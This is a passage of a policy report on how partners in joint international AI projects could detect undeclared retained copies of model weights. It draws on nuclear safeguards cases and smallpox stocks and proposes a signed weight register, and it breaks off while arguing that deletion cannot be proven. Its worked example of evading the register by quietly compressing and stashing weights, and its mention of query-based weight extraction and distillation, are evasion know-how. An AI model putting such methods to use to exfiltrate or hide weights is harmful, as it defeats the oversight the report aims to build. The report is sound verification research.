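# Detecting undeclared model copies retained by partners in joint AI projects

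## Joint AI projects, model weights and what counts as a copy

In a joint AI project, several states, companies or laboratories build or run an AI model together. Any partner that handles the model's files can copy them. The copy works as well as the original, and the original stays in place, so an auditor would not find anything missing. An undeclared copy is, roughly, one that a partner keeps and does not report. The other partners may care because the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, or because a private copy could be used outside the limits they agreed on. Whether they could find such a copy depends on what the files are, who has held them, and what exactly the partners promised to report.

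### What the files are

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of code and weights. The code is fairly short and describes a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in those calculations, and a large model can have a trillion of them. Developers start training with random weights and adjust them over trillions of words of text until the outputs become useful. Nearly everything a developer pays for in training ends up in the weights, and anyone who has them and the code can run the model.

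An adversary with the weights can also deploy the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor, according to an article on export controls in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Someone who only sends questions to the developer's servers is in a much weaker position, because the developer can refuse a request or close the account.

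Training takes weeks or months, and hardware can fail during that time, so the training software saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few hours. A checkpoint meant for resuming the run also contains the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. This makes the file several times larger than the weights alone. The finished model is the last checkpoint, usually saved after further training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

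Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a long secret number, so that it looks like noise to anyone without the key. It protects weights well when they are stored on a disk or sent over a cable. Protecting them in use is harder, because chips do arithmetic on the actual numbers, so something has to decrypt the weights before the model can answer. (Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size.) Unencrypted weights are called plaintext weights, and the most important fact about a partner is whether it can access them.

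A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to produce two different files that share one. Partners can therefore publish the hash of a model and later check whether a file is exactly that model, without publishing the model itself. But changing the last bit of one weight in a trillion gives a completely different hash, even though no user would notice a difference in the answers. A mismatch therefore doesn't rule out that a file is a nearly identical copy of the model.

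### How large a copy is

The size of a set of weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with a trillion parameters takes 10¹² × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Many models still work well with their weights rounded to 8 or even 4 bits each, a kind of compression called quantisation. At 4 bits, the same model takes 500 gigabytes (GB).

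| Contents of the file | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint for resuming training | about 14 | about 14 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 500 GB |

The checkpoint figure assumes one common recipe that stores, for each weight, 2 bytes for the 16-bit value, 4 for a more precise version of it, and 4 for each of two running averages. The 4-bit figure is slightly low because a quantised file also includes scaling factors for groups of weights. One 16-bit factor for every 128 weights adds about 16 GB.

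Shops sell pocket-sized 4 TB drives that can each hold the full 16-bit model or seven copies of the 4-bit version. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* also puts the weight files of advanced models in the terabyte range, and describes copying them as trivial for someone with unthrottled access. An inspector walking through a data centre could face thousands of drives, any one of which could hold a copy.

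### Arrangements that raise the question

The most direct case is a model that several countries build together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that mid-sized economies cannot keep up alone when the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. It calls on "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and hardware but not enough to stay at the frontier alone, to pool chips, researchers and data. It cites Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as similar projects, but concedes that multinational development of a frontier AI model has no direct precedent.

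The memo leaves the founding members to decide what happens to the finished weights. A note lists the options: license the models, have a central entity deploy them and give members access, release them openly, or combine these. The memo assumes licensing, for illustration only. Whether a copy is a violation, and how an inspector could show it, depends on this choice. After an open release anyone may hold the model, so secret copies of it are no longer worth looking for, though copies of unreleased checkpoints still are. Under central deployment a member should hold none of the weights, so any copy on its machines is a violation. Licensing makes violations harder to identify. If the licence comes with the files, every licensee has a legitimate copy, so finding the model on a partner's disk doesn't prove a violation unless the inspector can tell that the copy is not one of the declared ones.

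Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project founded by nine countries, including the United States, which would have 52% of the votes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people.) Releasing the weights would require a two-thirds majority as well as the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The proposal also includes encrypting the weights and distributing parts of them among the founding members, citing the risk that the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The plan therefore allows for a partner defecting, even among close allies. It also lists the larger number of actors as a drawback for information security.

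Access to another country's model raises a milder version of the problem. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-US nationals, including foreign employees of US companies, from using Mythos and Fable, then the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. Until then, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own computer systems, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A few days later, at the summit of the Group of Seven wealthy nations in Évian, leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use the American models, and one diplomat said that these could be countries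 or companies. The summit closed with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on AI's risks and opportunities, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The US government lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it.

The G7 talks concerned permission to use the models, and a partner that only sends questions to Anthropic's servers has no weights to keep. But the episode suggests a motive for keeping copies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) treats it as a reminder of how far other countries depend on the whims of the US government, and notes that some now want to build their own models while others would pool resources. A country that joins a project because it fears this dependence would probably also be tempted to keep a private copy as insurance against its new partners.

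In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company, began to offer frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI inside customers' own data centres, for organisations that cannot send sensitive information elsewhere. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that customers will reach the models through Bedrock, a service AWS manages. If the processing stays in the building, the weights presumably have to be there too. The customer owns the building and the supplier manages the software, so the safety of the weights depends on whatever separates the customer from the software. A state that hosts a foreign model on these terms is in much the same position as a partner in a joint project.

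### Who gets hold of plaintext weights

During training, the weights are split across the memory of thousands of chips, and checkpoints accumulate in the site's storage. A joint project may have several such sites. Abecassis and colleagues favour a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, but they also expect members to network data centres across borders for some of the training. Because connections between distant sites are slow, the usual methods give each site a full working copy of the model and exchange only updates. The memo cites a Franco-British collaboration on federated learning, in which each country trains on its own data and shares the results, as evidence that countries can pool computing power without centralising sensitive data. Federated learning normally sends the weights to every participant in every round, even though the data stays in its own country.

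Under Forethought's plan, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI in data centres spread across the founding countries, with half of them in the United States. Both the host government and the contractor could then have a way to get the files, and the contractor may well have its own models that would benefit from them.

After training, the model runs on machines that answer users' requests, which is called inference. Each of these hosts needs the weights in memory. Abecassis and colleagues observe that inference costs scale with the number of users in each country, while training costs do not. This suggests at least one host per member state, even where a single site did all the training.

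Backup systems make copies without anyone deciding to. Storage software commonly writes each file to several disks in case one fails, takes nightly snapshots and sends some of them to another building. A partner could therefore honestly declare every copy it holds and have another one the next day.

Evaluators may hold weights as well. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give joint testing by the US and UK AI safety institutes as an example of real collaboration between governments, and warn that this general kind of cooperation can expose sensitive information. An evaluator can test a model through the developer's servers without holding the weights, or it can copy the weights to its own machines, which tests of the model's internal workings may require. In October 2026 the Trump administration dropped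 its request that American developers not share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A day after that story, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unclear whether the administration's unpublished AI framework rules out sharing models with other foreign governments.

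A state that withdraws after three years has had three years of checkpoints on its machines, and the project loses most of its influence over that state on the day it leaves. Rule changes can create a similar problem with members who stay. Forethought's draft treaty is explicitly an interim arrangement, with final terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. A member could have to surrender a copy under the final terms that was lawful under the interim ones.

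Relatively few people inside each of these organisations need access to the model files. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require read access to the full weights of a frontier model. Limiting access helps protect against a rogue employee, as does the rule the US National Security Agency adopted after Edward Snowden's leaks, which requires two authorised people to approve any sensitive step. Neither measure helps when the partner itself wants the copy, because it employs both approvers.

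### A definition

An undeclared copy is a set of weights from the joint project, or a model made from them, that a partner holds without reporting it as the agreement requires. Abecassis and colleagues do not define a copy, so this definition is an inference from what an agreement would need.

"Partner" has to include the bodies that a partner controls, such as ministries, state laboratories and contractors, because otherwise the partner could move a copy to one of them. "Holds" is best read as being able to obtain the weights in plaintext without another partner's consent. An encrypted file counts if the partner also has the key, and so does a file on a rented server abroad. Intent is not part of the definition, but "as the agreement requires" brings in a deadline, so a checkpoint that the software wrote a minute ago is not yet a breach.

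Theft by outsiders is a separate problem with its own large literature. The RAND report sets out five security levels, the highest of which would need to withstand spy agencies with more than a thousand staff working on the attack. Those defences mostly protect holders of the weights from outsiders. If an outsider steals the weights from a partner, that partner has a breach to report but has not kept an undeclared copy. A partner that steals them from another partner does hold an undeclared copy. Outside theft and undeclared copying could be hard to tell apart in practice, since a partner might pass the files to a friendly company and report them stolen.

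Permission to keep a copy is also separate from the duty to report it. A licensee may be entitled to its copy and still fail to declare it. That copy counts as undeclared even if the other partners would have approved it at once, because when permitted copies are missing from the count, partners cannot use the count to identify the missing copies that matter. A copy that a partner openly reports but has no right to keep is a breach, but it does not need to be detected.

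Independent re-creation falls outside the definition. A partner that trains an equally good model from random weights, with its own chips and data, has copied nothing, so strong performance alone is poor evidence of a hidden copy. Such training is expensive, though. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and they warn that the figures are rough. What the partner's staff learned in the project would lower the cost, and they can use that knowledge without keeping any files.

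### Testing the definition

A byte-for-byte copy is the easy case. Every agreement should cover it, and an inspector who has obtained the file can identify it by its hash.

A forgotten backup is usually an exact file as well. If an administrator retires a storage system and a snapshot of the weights stays on a tape in a warehouse for four years, the agreement should cover that tape, because whoever finds it can run the model. The partner's intent should affect only the penalty. If the agreement punishes an honest late report as severely as a concealed copy, a partner that finds the tape has good reason to keep quiet, so a sensible agreement would let partners correct their declarations without punishment for a fixed time after a discovery. Because a partner that hid a copy deliberately will also claim to have forgotten it, this amnesty should apply only when the partner reports the copy before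 an inspector finds it.

Compressing a model changes its hash, so the 500 GB version of the model above matches nothing on any list of declared files, even though it may answer nearly as well as the original. Anyone could get around an agreement that listed only hashes by spending an afternoon compressing the model, so the agreement should cover any file computed from the weights, in any format. It could exempt versions so heavily compressed that they barely function, but the partners would then have to agree on how to test for that, and the exemption does not seem worth the likely dispute.

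An agreement must set how early in training a checkpoint counts as a copy. A checkpoint from the first hundredth of a run is a poor model that saves its holder little money, but one saved after nine-tenths of the computation preserves nine-tenths of the cost, or about $2.5 billion on the projection for 2027. It can also be more dangerous than the finished model if it dates from before the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The agreement should cover checkpoints from a stated fraction of the planned computation onwards, and a tenth seems a reasonable starting point. It should not require a signature for each one. A 90-day run that saves every four hours writes 540 checkpoints, which at 14 TB each would fill 7,560 TB, so the software deletes most of them as it goes. Partners can declare their schedule for saving and deleting checkpoints, then list every checkpoint they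 keep beyond it.

Partners are supposed to fine-tune the shared model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Abecassis and colleagues expect companies in member countries to build on it this way. An agreement still has to cover the resulting models and their descendants, or a partner could use one inexpensive round of training to turn a declared model into one outside the agreement. A hundred companies that each make ten versions a month would produce 12,000 a year, and a register that required full details of every one would soon be out of date. It would probably be enough for each partner to declare which bodies may make derivatives, for those bodies to keep their own lists, and for any derivative that leaves its declared site to get a full entry in the register. Some fine-tuning yields only a small add-on file that does nothing without the original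 weights. That file can stay off the register until someone merges it with those weights.

Developers usually store a large model in pieces, or shards. Suppose the 2 TB model comes as 64 files of about 31 GB each, and a partner has kept 63 of them. Read strictly, the definition might let this partner off, since it cannot obtain the complete weights. But it has more than 98% of the numbers. It could fill the gap with random values and retrain, probably for a small part of the original cost, though how small depends on which weights are missing. Two partners with 32 different files each are worse still, because neither has a working model and together they have the whole thing. The agreement should therefore cover shards from the first one, and inspectors should add up what they find across all partners. (Pieces from a proper cryptographic split are another matter, since too few of them reveal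 nothing.)

The remaining case is a model trained on the shared model's outputs. Winter-Levy describes this technique, distillation, as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI Frontiers calls it a partial reconstruction of the weights, which is too strong for the ordinary case, because behaviour carries over but the new model has its own weights, often a different number of them. AI Frontiers also reports OpenAI's suggestion that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model this way from OpenAI's o1. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model through queries alone, as AI Frontiers notes. Numbers obtained that way are weights, so the ordinary rule applies to them.

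If the agreement left out distillation, partners could easily get around it. A partner with a licensed copy could generate billions of words of output, train its own model on them, delete the original and truthfully declare that it holds none of the project's weights. But counting every model trained on the shared model's outputs would be too broad. Outputs of popular models end up all over the web, so almost any later model in a member country would count as a derivative. Outsiders with a paid account can also distil the model without being party to the agreement. It seems workable to count a model as a derivative when a partner deliberately trained it on more than a stated volume of the shared model's outputs, and to list such models separately in the declaration. This rule will be difficult to enforce because the new model may share no weights with the old one, and a partner that generates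 the text on its own machines also controls the record of how much it generated.

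## Declarations: checking what is reported and finding what is missing

A partner's declaration can describe a copy wrongly or leave one out. Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Correctness is easier to check. If a partner declares one copy of the finished model on a certain server, an inspector can go to the server, hash the file and compare the result with the hash on record. To check completeness, the inspector would have to rule out undeclared copies on every other drive the partner controls, and the declaration contains nothing to indicate which drives to search first.

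Most of the practical experience with this problem comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects countries without nuclear weapons to check that they are not making any. Its standard agreement with these countries requires it both to check what they report and to look for what they have left out, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a briefing from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. (The NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nearly all countries have given up nuclear weapons.) For about twenty years, the agency in practice concentrated on checking what countries reported.

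### How nuclear accounting works

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a ledger of the material in it. From time to time the staff measure everything and send the IAEA an itemised list giving the type, quantity, form and location of each batch. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency combines these lists with its own measurements to look for losses. The arithmetic is the same as for a shop's stocktake:

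unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 150 kg and ships 170 kg. According to its ledger, it should have 380 kg left. The staff measure 378 kg, so 2 kg are unaccounted for. There may have been no theft, because scales are imperfect and uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 kg, a gap of at least 2 kg in either direction will turn up by chance about one year in twenty. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for bombs, is enough for the possibility of a weapon not to be ruled out. A thief could probably take 1 kg from this plant unnoticed, but not 25 kg in a year.

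The method works because matter is conserved, so if someone takes a kilogram out of the plant, the plant is a kilogram short. But the ledger covers only plants that the state has told the agency about.

### Iraq, 1991

The drafters of the standard agreement saw this gap. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood writes that in 1970 and 1971 they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a state had reported, and that the agency had the legal right to look further all along. But inspectors evaluated each declared facility separately and did not try to establish whether the country had nuclear material anywhere else.

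Iraq took advantage of this. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it close to the research sites the IAEA had been inspecting (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). The accounts for the declared material could have balanced exactly every year without revealing any of the secret programme.

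Uncovering Iraq's whole nuclear programme took six years, more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites, and hundreds of interviews, according to an IAEA account. The UN Security Council backed the inspectors, who had far more authority than an ordinary safeguards agreement gives. Even so, after one team found key documents in September 1991, Iraq held the inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days. Partners in an AI project seem unlikely to grant one another such powers in advance.

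### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa, by contrast, wanted the inspectors to believe it. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its first declaration on 30 October. For years it had been enriching uranium at a pilot plant outside the safeguards system. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete, so its inspectors had to work out how much uranium the plant had produced since the 1970s.

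They did this by tracking uranium-235, which makes up about 0.711% of natural uranium. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and depleted uranium with less. The uranium-235 going in has to equal the total in the two outputs. A hypothetical plant that processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium into a 90% product would have made about 347 kg of product if the depleted uranium contained 0.40% uranium-235, and about 403 kg if it contained 0.35%. An error of 0.05 percentage points in measuring the depleted uranium would therefore hide 56 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

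The South African plant had measured its waste badly. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance, and noted that the plant had no formal programme for measuring depleted uranium because its managers considered it nearly worthless. The inspectors therefore turned to records kept for other purposes, such as electricity consumption since 1980 and logs of which parts of the plant were running. These records were consistent with the declared production. The inspectors were lucky to have them, since the rules require operators to keep records for only five years. The report concluded in September 1992 that the team had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

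Six months later, on 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and since dismantled them. It had completed six, and had made the uranium core and some other components for a seventh. The inspectors had missed this, although South Africa's declaration to them had not been false. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) explains that the country had to declare all its nuclear material but did not have to explain what it had once used the material for. The inspectors had even visited a site in the Kalahari desert where South Africa had prepared two shafts for underground tests. Officials readily let them in but claimed not to know exactly what had happened there.

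After the announcement, the inspectors also had to check that all the weapons uranium had come back. By September 1993 they had made 22 trips and examined many thousands of operating records, and the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk enough for ordinary measurement error to explain it. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, and that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had returned to safeguarded stores. It could not conclude the same about the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons programme, because nobody had recorded those transfers. South Africa had also destroyed most of the weapons documents in the week before de Klerk's speech.

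Von Baeckmann and colleagues report that at a second, larger enrichment plant, inspectors found that the operating records for one period showed far more uranium-235 going to the waste store than the accounting records did. Samples from the store confirmed the operating records. Engineers had recorded what the plant was actually doing, but the accountants had entered assumed values. Correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy.

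Independent estimates suggest how much doubt remained. Cochran (1994), in *Highly enriched uranium production for South African nuclear weapons*, estimated that total production was equivalent to 735 kg of 90% enriched uranium, give or take 53 kg, and that this was enough for twelve Hiroshima-type bombs. That is about 61 kg per bomb, so the margin of error was nearly one bomb's worth either way. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) gives a figure of about 990 kg at an average enrichment of 68%. The two estimates are equivalent to roughly 662 kg and 673 kg of uranium-235, which is close agreement given that the plant had shut down 25 years before the second estimate.

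This case was about as favourable as inspectors could hope for, because South Africa let them go wherever they asked. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, considers the accounting complicated but well within the agency's abilities. A partner hiding a copy of a model will not cooperate as fully as South Africa did.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

On 4 May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel and has to be extracted chemically. North Korea said it had extracted plutonium once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods.

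Inspectors took swabs from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle fresh plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was extracted. After one year nearly 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed, and after three years more than 13%. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the swabs pointed to separate extractions in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium traces in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium that North Korea had presented, which suggested that the country had processed other fuel.

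Mistakes in declarations are common, and closer investigation usually clears them up, as an IAEA statement on the case notes. North Korea offered several explanations, including that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought explanations like this could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove boxes.

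So the declaration was wrong, but the samples could not show by how much. The undeclared plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms", according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Albright, relying partly on intelligence reports, gives a possible range of 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. To narrow down the amount, the agency wanted to sample two suspected waste sites. Inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building, but older satellite photographs showed two storeys. Someone had since piled earth against the lower storey, turning it into a basement.

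North Korea refused access, and when the IAEA's board insisted, the country announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its agreement. In May and June 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so quickly that inspectors could not record where in the core each fuel rod had been, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence about its past. Nearly a decade later the agency still could not say whether the original declaration was complete.

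In this case, a few swabs disproved a government's account of its own laboratory because the people who wrote the declaration evidently did not foresee what the swabs would reveal. That is encouraging for anyone looking for hidden copies of a model, but a model file has no equivalent of americium. Copying the file leaves no residue in the weights, and the partner's own computer sets the date stamp on the copy.

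### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, which states could sign alongside the standard agreement. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform programme behind it, describes the changes in an article published by the IAEA (2003). States that sign must report on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and can take environmental samples outside declared locations.

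According to Rockwood, the agency already had a duty to check completeness, and the protocol gave it better tools for doing so. The agency used to check the accounts of one plant at a time. Now it checks whether everything it knows about a country is consistent, such as whether imports match the declared programme or whether a plant that is supposed to be shut shows signs of use. Krawec thinks the system works because the agency compares independent sources in this way.

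Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of inspections under the Additional Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is decent evidence that the protocol works, but there have been few known attempts to cheat the stronger system, and violations that remain secret cannot be counted. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA through all three of these cases, acknowledged that no safeguards system can give absolute assurance. Hooper adds that inspectors can do little about completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state. His department drew no formal conclusion about completeness for states that had not signed the protocol.

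### Smallpox

Smallpox virus is a better analogy for model weights than uranium because the virus multiplies. A laboratory can send one sample away and keep another in the freezer, and either sample can be used to grow any amount of virus. Adding up quantities is therefore pointless, so the World Health Organization (WHO) instead counted the laboratories that held the virus.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the virus and died. By then, laboratory stocks were the main remaining danger, and the WHO was pressing their holders to destroy them or hand them over to a few approved centres. About 75 laboratories had reported having the virus in the mid-1970s. By 1984 the number had fallen to two, the Centers for Disease Control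 and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow, whose collection moved to Siberia ten years later. The WHO relied mainly on what governments and laboratories told it.

On 1 July 2014, staff of the US Food and Drug Administration found boxes containing 327 old vials while clearing out a cold storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move. Six of the vials had labels indicating smallpox. The vials seemed to date from the 1950s, and the laboratory had belonged to another agency, the National Institutes of Health, until 1972. The CDC tested the six vials and grew live virus from two of them. In February 2015 it destroyed all six in front of WHO observers.

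As far as anyone knows, nobody had lied. The official count had fallen from 75 laboratories to two while six vials sat in a forgotten box, and they were eventually found during a move. The backup tape in the warehouse could be overlooked in the same way, but it would probably be harder to recognize, because the vials had a label that a passing scientist could read and an encrypted archive on an old tape probably would not.

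Counting holders also does little to constrain what they do. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox for weapons by the tonne in the 1980s, when it was one of the two approved holders of the virus.

### Signing a model

A register of weights could build on tools the software industry already has. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard format for signing AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain how it works in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A program hashes every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest. The developer signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature is genuine,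 hash the files again and see whether any have changed.

A signature can also cover statements about how the developer made a model and from which inputs. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), discusses such statements. It recommends a new signature for every derived model, including fine-tuned, distilled and compressed ones, so that the signatures form a family tree. It also recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and its release.

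These tools protect a model's recipients against tampering but do much less to stop someone from keeping a copy. CoSAI lists the detection of unauthorised distribution among the benefits, but its example is a company that releases a model and falsely attributes it to someone else. A partner with a secret copy does not want to attribute it to anyone. In the OpenSSF format, the signature is a separate file, so the partner can delete it and the model will run as before.

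### A register for weights

Signed manifests are still a good basis for declarations. None of these sources proposes a register of copies for a joint AI project, so the following design is an inference from the nuclear and software cases. The register would have an entry for each event in the life of a copy.

| Event | What the entry records | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| The project keeps a checkpoint | Hashes, size, date, training run and step | The site and a second partner |
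| A copy goes to another site | Hashes, both locations, time, whether the sender keeps its copy | Sender and receiver |
| A copy moves within a site | Building, serial numbers of the drives, who holds the encryption key | The site |
| A partner makes a derivative | Hashes of the old and new models, method, dates | The maker |
| A partner destroys a copy | Serial numbers, method, time | The site and a witness |

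The destruction entry is only a statement that someone erased the copy, and proving it is a separate problem.

Splitting the same weights into 32 files instead of 64 changes all the file hashes, so the partners should agree on a standard order for the weights and hash them in that order. An encrypted copy needs two hashes, one of the encrypted file and one of the weights inside, so that an inspector without the key can still match it to a register entry. Each register entry should also include the hash of the previous entry. If every partner keeps its own copy of the register, nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry, because all the later hashes would stop matching.

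Hashing takes little computing time. At 2 GB per second, the 2 TB model takes about 17 minutes and a 14 TB checkpoint takes just under two hours. CoSAI suggests hashing a large model's files in parallel, which would be faster still. The register is a more serious concern, because a list of every place where the weights are stored would be very useful to a thief. It would have to be confidential, as declarations to the IAEA are.

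Krawec considers a similar idea, an inventory of the hardware in each data centre, and rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one. This is less of a problem for a joint project, since the partners can make the register a condition of membership. The IAEA also had to reconstruct fifteen years of South African production, whereas a joint project that opens its register before training starts has a first inventory of zero and no past to reconstruct. Partners that adopt a register halfway through, or bring existing models into the project, lose this advantage for weights that predate the register.

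The register would produce a balance for each site:

expected copies = opening copies + copies made + copies received − copies destroyed

The formula no longer includes shipments, because sending a file does not remove it from the sender's site. A site that starts the month with six copies, makes four, receives one and destroys three should have eight at the end. If the inspector finds eight, the declaration is correct.

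### One copy it catches and one it misses

Suppose a partner receives the finished model on 4 March and reports on 1 June that it has destroyed its only copy. On 20 June one of its ministries registers a new model for translating legal documents. The entry names the finished model as the parent and says that the fine-tuning took nine days. The ministry must therefore have had the parent model on 11 June, ten days after the partner reported destroying its only copy. Either one of the dates is wrong, or a copy survived, or the ministry obtained one from somebody else without a signed transfer. The inspectors can't tell which from the register, but they have a specific question to ask and know which office to ask. They should expect most such questions to have mundane answers. South Africa, too, had to correct several errors in its first declaration.

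Suppose that in April, while the partner's copy is still legitimate, one of its administrators compresses the model to 4 bits per weight and writes the 500 GB result to a portable drive, which takes a little over eight minutes at 1 GB per second. The drive goes into a safe. On 1 June the partner destroys its declared copy in front of a witness, who truthfully signs the record. The register for the site shows no opening copies, none made, one received and one destroyed, so the balance is zero, and the inspector finds no copies. Every hash and signature in the register is valid. The register will not reveal the copy on the drive unless the partner does something with it that creates another record.

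### Can accounting work for something that copies?

The main argument against using accounting for model weights at all is that copying a file leaves nothing missing. Nuclear accounting relies on finding an unexplained difference between the material recorded at a site and the material present. In 2023, IAEA inspectors found that drums of uranium concentrate were missing from a declared site in Libya, and later confirmed that most of them had turned up nearby, as Mining Weekly's *IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for* reports. If someone had been able to duplicate the drums and take only the copies, the inspectors would have found the full number on every visit.

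This is true of the balance, but inspectors caught North Korea because its story didn't match other evidence, not because of the balance. A false story about weights can also conflict with other evidence. Storage systems log large reads, data centre software records which jobs ran on which chips, and purchasing departments know how many drives they bought. The engineers' logs at the South African enrichment plant were more accurate than the official accounts because the engineers needed them to run the plant, and the same is probably true of the logs used to run a computing cluster. Inspectors can also interview the staff.

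The partner owns the logs and can edit them, so the best defence is probably to make later edits difficult. If each site sends the other partners a hash of its logs every hour, it can still falsify an entry, but only within that hour. At that point it can't know what an employee will say two years later, or which of its suppliers' records the other partners will obtain. North Korea had plenty of time to write its declaration and was still caught out by evidence it hadn't anticipated.

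Even so, the nuclear record probably makes accounting look more promising for model weights than it is. A state that makes undeclared plutonium needs a reactor, a chemical plant, somewhere to put the waste and a large staff, and all of these create evidence over several years. An administrator working alone can make an undeclared copy of the weights in eight minutes. The evidence that could contradict a false declaration comes mostly from using the copy, and a partner that wants one as insurance may not use it for years.

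As an example with invented numbers, suppose the other partners think there is a 20% chance that one member is hiding a copy. If a hidden copy would be in use, cross-checking the logs might have a 50% chance of exposing it, and a clean result should lower their estimate to about 11%. If the copy would be stored unused and the same checks had only a 5% chance of finding it, a clean result should lower the estimate to only about 19%.

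## Deletion and what can be proved about it

Suppose the partner with the drive in its safe also signs a statement that it has deleted every copy of the model. A partner with nothing to hide would sign the same statement, so if the others put the chance of a hidden copy at 20% before the signature, they should still put it at 20% afterwards. Cryptographers have looked for a message that would be better evidence of deletion, but no such message can exist for ordinary digital data.

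### Why no message can prove that every copy is gone

The argument has three premises:

- Anyone who can read ordinary data can copy it without changing the original.
- The copy can sit on any device, including one unknown to the verifier (the party doing the checking).
- A partner that keeps a copy can still send every message that a partner without one could send.

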